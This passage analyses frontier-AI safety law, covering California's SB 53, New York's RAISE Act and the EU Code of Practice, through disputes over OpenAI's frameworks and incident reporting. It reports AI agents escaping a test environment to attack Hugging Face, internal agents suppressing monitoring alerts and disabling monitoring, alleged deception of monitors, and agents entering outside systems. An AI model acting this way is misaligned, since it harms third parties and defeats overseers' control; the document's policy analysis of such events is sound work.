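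The incidents explain the timing of most of these decisions better than the frameworks do. The frameworks contributed a threshold that made one set of test results hard to ignore, and a committee whose job was to read them. They did not specify how long a pause should last or what should end it. During the pause, OpenAI wrote the conditions for restarting, and then decided that it had met them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI has since begun to ask for structured safety documentation before frontier training continues, which would at least put the conditions in writing first.

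By 2026 the frameworks were no longer purely voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fitted the new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the Californian law, a large developer that broke its own published framework could be fined up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's lawyers therefore had a reason, absent in 2023, to care about the wording of its promises.

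## California's duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

The fine comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its state Senate bill number. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It made California the first state with a law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

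The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) mainly requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. Developers still choose almost everything in the framework, as they did when frameworks were voluntary, but breaking it is now illegal. The Legislature's stated aim was more transparency, and it noted that safety would still depend partly on developers "taking due care", which SB 53 does not itself require.

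### Which companies and which dangers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it would exceed the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, though neither stage would do so alone. The law covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

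Most of the demanding duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford compliance than to how dangerous its models are. A developer with billions from investors and a very powerful model, but little revenue, would not count as large. It would have to publish a basic report with each model it released and tell the state about serious incidents, but it would not have to write a framework. SB 53 also allows fines only against large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that ignores its duties.

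These thresholds are highly transparent in Diver's sense, but they could go out of date if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing. The Legislature anticipated this and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the definitions, though only the Legislature can act on the advice. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

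The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Both figures are far lower than those that define severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

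### What the law makes a developer do

A framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. It must explain how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews the tests and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessors, the protection of model weights, serious incidents, internal governance, the use of national and international standards, and updates to the framework. Finally, it must address the risk from models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

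The law requires a developer to describe each approach but sets no minimum standard for it. A developer could address the use of outside assessors by writing that it will consult them when it sees fit. SB 53 also does not require a company to state what probability of catastrophe it would accept, something Stelling and colleagues found missing from every framework they graded.

The other duties vary a good deal in how much they leave to the developer.

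| Duty | Kind | Who settles the content |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Procedural | The developer |
| Review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Procedural, with exact deadlines | The developer, apart from the deadlines |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Prescriptive for basic facts, procedural for risk assessments | The Legislature lists the headings, and the developer does the assessing |
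| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months | Procedural | The developer, which may also set another "reasonable schedule" |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Prescriptive | The Legislature |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Principle | The Attorney General and the courts |
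| Do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers | Prescriptive | The Legislature |

The exact requirements mostly concern documentation. A clerk could check that a transparency report gives the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but these facts don't make anyone safer. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in a system card, and may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require any particular test or minimum score, and developers do not need official approval to release a model.

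Even so, the law now requires reports that used to be voluntary. A large developer that released a model above the computing threshold without a system card or similar report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now be breaking the law, whatever its framework said.

SB 53 creates no inspectors either, so it relies heavily on employees to reveal what a company has left out. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain staff from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

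These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found evidence of danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The fine of up to $1 million for each violation also covers missed reports and misleading statements. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For the smallest company that could face the fine, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law does not explain how to count violations, so it is not yet clear whether releasing a model without a required assessment counts as one violation or many.

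SB 53 allows fines when a company breaks a commitment in its framework, but not when the commitment is weak. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder for the Attorney General to enforce than specific ones such as numerical thresholds. They may also weaken their frameworks, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within thirty days after the change. Publicity may deter some of them, but the law has no other safeguard against revisions like the one Anthropic made in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

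Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and New York has followed it fairly closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's text. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so only California has required companies to comply so far. Under the New York law, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual fifteen days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

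### Who decides what a framework means

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required.

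These safeguards address the risk of a model misbehaving on its own, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required them for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project took this to mean that a High rating alone triggered the requirement. If so, OpenAI broke its framework, and therefore the law, on the day it released the model.

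OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it interpreted as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI had set out this interpretation in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it believed the model lacked such autonomy. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

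The second condition is sensible because a model that loses track of a task after an hour is unlikely to pursue a harmful plan of its own, however well it writes attack code. But this is an argument about what the framework should have required, and SB 53 makes a developer comply with the framework it published.

OpenAI, which had written the duty and interpreted it, also judged whether the model met the second condition, long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on proxy tests and expert opinion, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not show that the new model fell short, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

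The timing also raises the legal question of whether the passage in the system card clarified the framework or changed it. If it only clarified the framework, SB 53 required nothing more. If it materially changed what the framework demanded, OpenAI had thirty days to publish the amended framework with a justification. The answer depends on how clear the original text was. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Neither Calvin nor OpenAI was neutral, since the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the bill, lists Encode among the sponsors, and OpenAI faced a possible fine.

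In contract law, courts have long tended to handle this problem by reading an ambiguous document against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule, but it does require courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the Attorney General. OpenAI could reply that a court should resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the defendant. That principle makes sense when a legislature wrote the unclear text, but applying it to text the defendant wrote would reward a company for drafting badly.

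OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the sentence before it released the model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. For the same reason, the case matters less for safety than it first appears, since the amendment would have made the release plainly lawful without changing the model.

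The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A ruling would have helped every developer, because each must now by law follow a document that it wrote without considering how a court would read it.

### Which framework counts

OpenAI added a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, before the next complaint. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), this framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in the four categories that the European code lists: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier calls for its own safeguards.

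In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had never published these tiers and had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models did not mention the tiers and had no sections corresponding to the four categories.

This complaint is much easier to check than the first, because anyone can look in a system card for a number between one and three, and two readers are unlikely to disagree about whether it is there. Readers can agree on whether a company has met a procedural duty when the company has written that duty precisely. OpenAI did not tell Forlini that it had published the tiers, but said that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained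 how its practices aligned with particular regulations.

OpenAI's answer shifts the dispute from what the framework means to which document is the framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which could describe either document or both together. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework, and in September it relied on the Frontier Governance Framework. If the later document only explains the earlier one, its tiers may not be binding. But OpenAI published it to show compliance with the law, and a reader would reasonably take its commitment to rate every model as binding.

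If a court agreed with the Midas Project about which document counts, OpenAI would have failed to comply with its framework unless it had assigned the tiers. If it assigned them but kept them private, it would probably have broken a different clause, which requires the transparency report to summarise the results of assessments made under the framework. The duty to summarise might not extend to harmful manipulation, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not name it.

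The omission matters more for safety in the loss-of-control category than in the hacking category. OpenAI had already rated Astra's hacking ability Critical under the Preparedness Framework, so the public would have learned little more from a tier on a second scale. OpenAI had no equivalent rating for loss of control because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of that risk. By the time OpenAI released Astra, its agents had already attacked Hugging Face. The missing loss-of-control tier may therefore mean that OpenAI had not assessed the danger that had just materialised.

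OpenAI had also written about the danger of manipulation because the four-part scheme, which has European origins, required it to. SB 53 does not require tiers, and California never told OpenAI to rate manipulation. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, so anything it includes to satisfy another regulator may become enforceable in California too. This is an easy way for the public to gain protection, but it also gives companies a reason to keep such commitments out of any document that a Californian court might treat as the framework.

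### An incident that the definition may miss

The July attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of the law, because nobody disputes that something went badly wrong. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office sued over the attack in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents worked together, and records OpenAI's claim that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

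SB 53 requires a developer to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Critical safety incident | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | No reported damage near $1 billion, and no reported casualties |
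| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the last meaning gives the state much of a case. The agents were in an evaluation, but it tested hacking ability and was not designed to see whether they would deceive OpenAI. However, an agent can escape from a test environment without deceiving anyone, by finding a route that its developer forgot to close. The Attorney General accuses OpenAI's models in general of trying "to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), but he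 would still have to connect that behaviour with this attack. An employee of the developer is also the first to decide whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased" risk, when choosing whether to file a report.

A later discovery fits the definition more closely. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. That looks like subverting the developer's controls outside a test, but a court would still have to find that the agents had used deception and that the risk had materially increased.

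If OpenAI considered the July attack reportable, its report was due by 5 August at the latest, fifteen days after it announced the incident. The public cannot easily check whether it filed one, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law and the state will not publish its first annual summary, anonymized and aggregated, until 2027. There are good reasons to keep technical details of a new vulnerability secret, but the secrecy also covers whether a company filed a report at all, which outsiders would need to know to tell whether it had complied.

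The Attorney General's complaint suggests that the reporting duty had not given the state complete information. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state obtained the figure through an investigation, and in November it was still complaining that OpenAI would not provide details of all the incidents. If the law had required developers to report every escape from a test environment, the state should already have had most of those details.

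Other recent episodes fall even further outside the definition. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by advocacy groups against several developers, collects press reports of agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and gave the Philadelphia police a false tip. As the complaint describes them, none of these episodes killed or injured anyone.

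This is the error of misspecification that Diver associated with exact rules. Two lawyers could agree on whether most incidents involved "death or bodily injury", but the phrase leaves out events that regulators would most like to study. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from, and the case for doing so is stronger for catastrophes that have not yet happened. The Legislature could have required a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computers and still spared developers from reporting every trivial fault, which may have been its aim. That condition would also be easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk".

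### The state goes to court

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint's cover page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. Both are much older than SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes public nuisances as harms that affect a community or a considerable number of people.

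SB 53 does not appear on the complaint's cover page or in its opening paragraphs. Accounts of the suit in International Business Times UK and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describe claims of unfair competition and public nuisance but do not mention SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices and so lets the state use a breach of another statute to prove unfair competition. The opening paragraphs allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Both resemble conduct that SB 53 forbids.

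The older laws offer the state remedies that SB 53 lacks. Apart from its whistleblower provisions, SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only a fine. In this suit he wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he considers unlawful. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only the eighty losses of control, the penalties for the two named defendants would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. An order to change OpenAI's practices would probably still matter more to the state than the money.

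The older laws also avoid SB 53's definitions. Under SB 53, the state would have to tie any misleading statements by OpenAI about catastrophic risk to fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could also defend itself by showing that a statement was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. This broad wording lets Bonta pursue conduct that legislators did not foresee when they wrote SB 53, as Diver's analysis would predict. It also gave OpenAI much less warning of what the state would consider adequate.

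The complaint's central allegation is that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He also objects to OpenAI deliberately removing safeguards from models during experiments. Removing them has a legitimate purpose, since testers learn little from a model that refuses to hack. But it makes containment more important, and the state's case looks stronger on that point. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

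The state accuses OpenAI of obstruction as well, claiming that the company answered subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If OpenAI did this to staff whom SB 53 protects, it could have violated those protections, which were meant to make up for the absence of inspectors.

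OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem all the major developers had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

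Some evidence supports the claim that OpenAI is not alone. Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems broke into places they should not have entered. Johnson also notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the whole industry works this way, one company's culture is unlikely to be the only explanation. But a common practice can still be negligent, and a shared weakness is a better argument for a rule that binds every developer than for taking no action against one of them.

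The advocacy groups had made the wider argument in court four days earlier. Their suit, which also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups could not have sued for SB 53's fines, which only the Attorney General may seek. They ask for an injunction and argue that no developer has a realistic plan for preventing further harm. That argument is about whether safety measures are adequate, and a company's measures can be inadequate even if it has fully followed its framework.

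As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the state's allegations, according to International Business Times UK. It also cautions that the eighty losses of control are the company's own count, not eighty confirmed cyberattacks. If the nuisance claim reaches judgment, the court will have to weigh the potential harm of unsafe testing against its value to society. A judge would then decide, after the event and with evidence from both sides, how securely a developer must contain a dangerous model, which SB 53 had left to the developer.

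## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

European law settles more of this in advance. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to control the large-scale risks their models pose, and a detailed code sets out one way to do so. The European Commission's AI Office judges whether a developer has done enough, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that have not.

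### Three layers of text

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the duties in only a few lines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts four: developers must test their models to find systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure. A systemic risk is one that arises from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The duties are principles, so a company could claim to have assessed a risk after a year of experiments or after a single meeting.

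The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who wrote the code assumed that only five to fifteen companies would have to meet these duties. In a statement reproduced with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to consider criteria based on what models can do.

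The Commission published the second layer, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every company that supplies a general-purpose model. The Commission describes the third, on safety and security, as relevant only to the few companies that Article 55 covers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments and divides most of those into specific measures.

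Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to form the third layer. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The Code gives weaker assurance, because its opening lines say that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". According to CSET, signatories still have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

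A developer may refuse to sign the Code, but it must then show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines suggest that the developer compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, so the Code may still serve as a benchmark for companies that reject it.

### From framework to incident report

The safety chapter takes a developer through eight stages. At each one, the Code fixes some things and leaves others to the company.

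| Stage | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Final approval at least two weeks before release; an unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days of approval | Which processes to adopt, and when to run lighter tests during development |
| Identifying risks | Four risks always count: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Which other risks are systemic, and which scenarios to study |
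| Analysing risks | State-of-the-art tests, some of them open-ended, and independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Which tests to run, and whether to estimate risk in numbers or words |
| Accepting risks | Measurable risk tiers for each of the four risks, a safety margin, and no release while a risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie, how wide the margin is, and what counts as acceptable |
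| Mitigations | A list of security objectives | Which safeguards to use against misuse or misbehaviour |
| Model Report | A list of contents, and delivery to the AI Office by the day of release | The argument that the risks are acceptable |
| Responsibility | Four roles: oversight, management, monitoring and assurance | Who fills them |
| Incident reports | Deadlines of two to fifteen days | In the first instance, whether an event was serious |

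The framework resembles the one California requires, but in its yearly review the developer must also assess whether the framework is adequate for the risks of its models and record any occasion on which it failed to follow the framework, neither of which California requires. A near miss can trigger an earlier review. The developer must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, which gives the AI Office a chance to ask about safeguards before the developer needs them.

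A company must address the four named risks, whether or not it considers them its responsibility. It must also look for other risks, starting from broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights, and its testing must include a search for unexpected behaviour. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that no company had a real process for finding dangers it had not already listed, so this part of the Code required something companies were not already doing.

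The Code allows a developer to give its estimate of probability and severity as a score such as "moderate" instead of a numerical distribution. A developer can therefore still avoid stating what probability of catastrophe it would tolerate.

#### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

The rule on outside evaluators is firmer. They must be financially and managerially independent of the developer and must get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, twenty business days is enough time for an evaluation for most risks and methods.

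A developer can skip this step if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial gains, and must not pose materially different risks. Any model already on the market when the Commission published the chapter can serve as the reference, provided the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Small, cheap models will often qualify, but a flagship model that outperforms its predecessor on dangerous capabilities will not.

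The other exception applies when a developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. A public call open for twenty business days would suffice. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself in the Model Report. This exception is easier to abuse, because a company could offer terms that few good evaluators would accept.

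#### Who draws the line

Developers have the most freedom in deciding what risk is acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much a company has to decide for itself. It suggests a cyber tier that a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR adds that its tiers and safeguards "are not prescribed by the Code" and that the safeguards may be insufficient. A developer could write eighty hours instead of eight and still have a measurable tier. It would have to justify the choice to the AI Office, but the Code gives no number to check it against.

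The Code is stricter about the scale of tiers, which must include at least one above the model's current level so that the developer always has a further danger sign to watch for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's European framework, has three cyber tiers. The third repeats, almost word for word, the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, the model seems to have reached the top of this scale as well.

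OpenAI may have a fourth tier in its confidential version or in a later edition. If it doesn't, the AI Office could find that OpenAI had departed from the Code by counting the rows of a table, without having to judge whether Astra is safe.

#### Safeguards, reports and deadlines

The Code lists safeguards that a developer might choose against misuse and misbehaviour, from filtering training data to limiting access to vetted users. Its requirements on model theft are much more specific. The developer must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. An appendix lists measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, and a developer that departs from them must achieve the same objective in another way. The appendix is therefore a prescriptive rule, but a developer can choose to meet a performance standard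 instead.

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, so the exemption makes sense for each company individually. But one careless open release can exempt every developer with a weaker model. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its safeguards when a competitor does.

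The Model Report must give the developer's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable and the conditions under which they would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can look at raw behaviour as well as scores. The developer normally has to supply an update every six months for its most capable models.

The public sees much less than officials do, because a signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires publication but specifies little about content. The Code's content requirements are much more extensive, but most of the resulting material goes to officials.

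The commitment on responsibility sets a broad duty and a precise way to meet it. A company may organise itself as it likes, but under the Code it is presumed to have done enough if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk and a senior executive with no role in research or products monitors that risk. This would have been a real change for most developers, since Stelling and colleagues gave the median company a score of zero for having a senior risk officer.

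Incident reports have the firmest deadlines. A developer has two days to report that its model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

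The July attack on Hugging Face fits the five-day category far better than any of California's four definitions, because the category doesn't require an injury. If the five days ran from OpenAI's public announcement, a report was due by 26 July. A lawyer could object that the AI Act defines a serious incident by its harms, without mentioning cybersecurity breaches, and that the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions. OpenAI apparently didn't rely on this argument, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act.

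### Three phrases and two honest readers

People acting in good faith can quickly agree on whether a report contains five samples, but it is harder to agree on how to apply the phrases that bear most directly on safety.

Under the Code, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but it doesn't specify how many attempts to assume or how much to rely on a developer's other protections. Readers who accept the same test result could therefore disagree about whether a safeguard is robust enough. One could consider Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 per cent robust, given OpenAI's other protections. Another could object that attackers try more than once. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would get past the refusals at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent.

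The code requires tests to be "at least state-of-the-art". Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice, which it defines as whatever developers accept among themselves as best. This guards against the problem Edelman described, because companies can't lower the state of the art simply by agreeing with one another. But the definition leaves room for disagreement about when a new method counts. If a university laboratory published a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities, one reader could expect developers to adopt it at their next release, while another could wait until somebody had shown that it works on the largest models.

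The code requires many measures only to be "appropriate". Under its glossary, a developer can meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An introductory clause adds that appropriate measures will "often" have to match the state of the art. Two readers could therefore agree on every fact about a safeguard and still disagree on whether it has to match the state of the art.

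Under the Code, readers should resolve doubts about its meaning in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. This makes creative compliance harder, because a company that follows the wording but defeats the purpose has misread the Code under its own rule of interpretation, though readers can still disagree about what the Code requires. The main difference from California is whose interpretation counts first. OpenAI interpreted its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, whereas under the AI Act a public authority can reject a developer's interpretation and act on its own interpretation. To find out how much interpretations differ, the AI Office could have two teams grade the same Model Report separately, much as Diver proposed.

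### Who signed, and what they were doing already

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not on the Commission's list of signatories.

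Companies' signatures are weak evidence that the Code changed their behavior if they already did what it asks. In a study published in April 2025, Lily Stelling's team searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for precedents for each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not assess whether those companies complied, and a relevant passage may commit a company to much less than the measure requires.

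CSET nonetheless considers that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both findings can be right, because a code can consist largely of practices that some developer already follows and still require a great deal of each developer. In the later grading of twelve frameworks, a company that combined the best existing provisions would have scored about three times the median.

The companies revised their frameworks in different ways after July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company frameworks with the Code's measures, dates xAI's framework to 20 August and Google DeepMind's to 22 September. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four named risks. xAI dropped the thresholds in its draft, although it had agreed weeks earlier to a chapter of the Code that requires measurable risk tiers.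 Enforcement was then a year away, and a confidential framework may contain more than the public one.

OpenAI's public summary is looser than the Code in places. The Code commits signatories to ensure that outside evaluators test their models unless an exception applies, but OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside input, which "may include" independent evaluators. The Code also requires an updated report on the most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, while OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update. Stelling's graders gave lower marks for this change from "will" to "may". OpenAI has given the AI Office a fuller document, or should have, so only the AI Office can tell whether OpenAI's actual commitments are weaker than the Code or just its summary of them.

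The notification of the Hugging Face attack is better evidence of changed conduct, because OpenAI told a regulator about an event that killed or injured no one. But OpenAI had already announced the attack by the time a report was due, so the reporting duty did not make it public.

### Did the Code change OpenAI's list of dangers?

The Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework was written for regulators, so these two categories were probably included at least partly because of them.

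There is strong evidence that the Code led OpenAI to bring manipulation back as a risk category. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. Manipulation is on the Code's list of risks but not in California's definition of catastrophic risk, so without the Code OpenAI would have had little reason to bring it back. OpenAI also describes the document as its summary for the purposes of the Code, and its definitions of cyber and weapons risks follow the Code's wording closely.

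OpenAI's definition of loss of control draws on at least two legal sources. It begins with the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is the Code's language. The rest follows the wording of California's SB 53 on escaping control and on conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. SB 53 alone might have been enough to produce this category. OpenAI had also studied parts of the problem before either the Code or SB 53 took effect, as the research topics in its Preparedness Framework show.

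The Code changed what OpenAI wrote about manipulation, but OpenAI's framework gives little evidence of a change in practice. The framework contains no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires them for all four named risks. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. This view is reasonable because a campaign depends on how people use a model over weeks. But a signatory that holds it has to persuade the AI Office, and until then the Code still requires a measurable tier.

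Loss of control does have three tiers, which range from basic awareness of being tested to evading human control without detection. OpenAI describes them as exploratory too, except where they concern AI that improves itself. Europe required the loss-of-control heading, but its most visible consequence so far has been a later dispute over whether Californian law required OpenAI to publish its models' tiers. The dispute arose because OpenAI also presents the same document as its framework under that law.

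### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them against model developers. For models released before the duties applied, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

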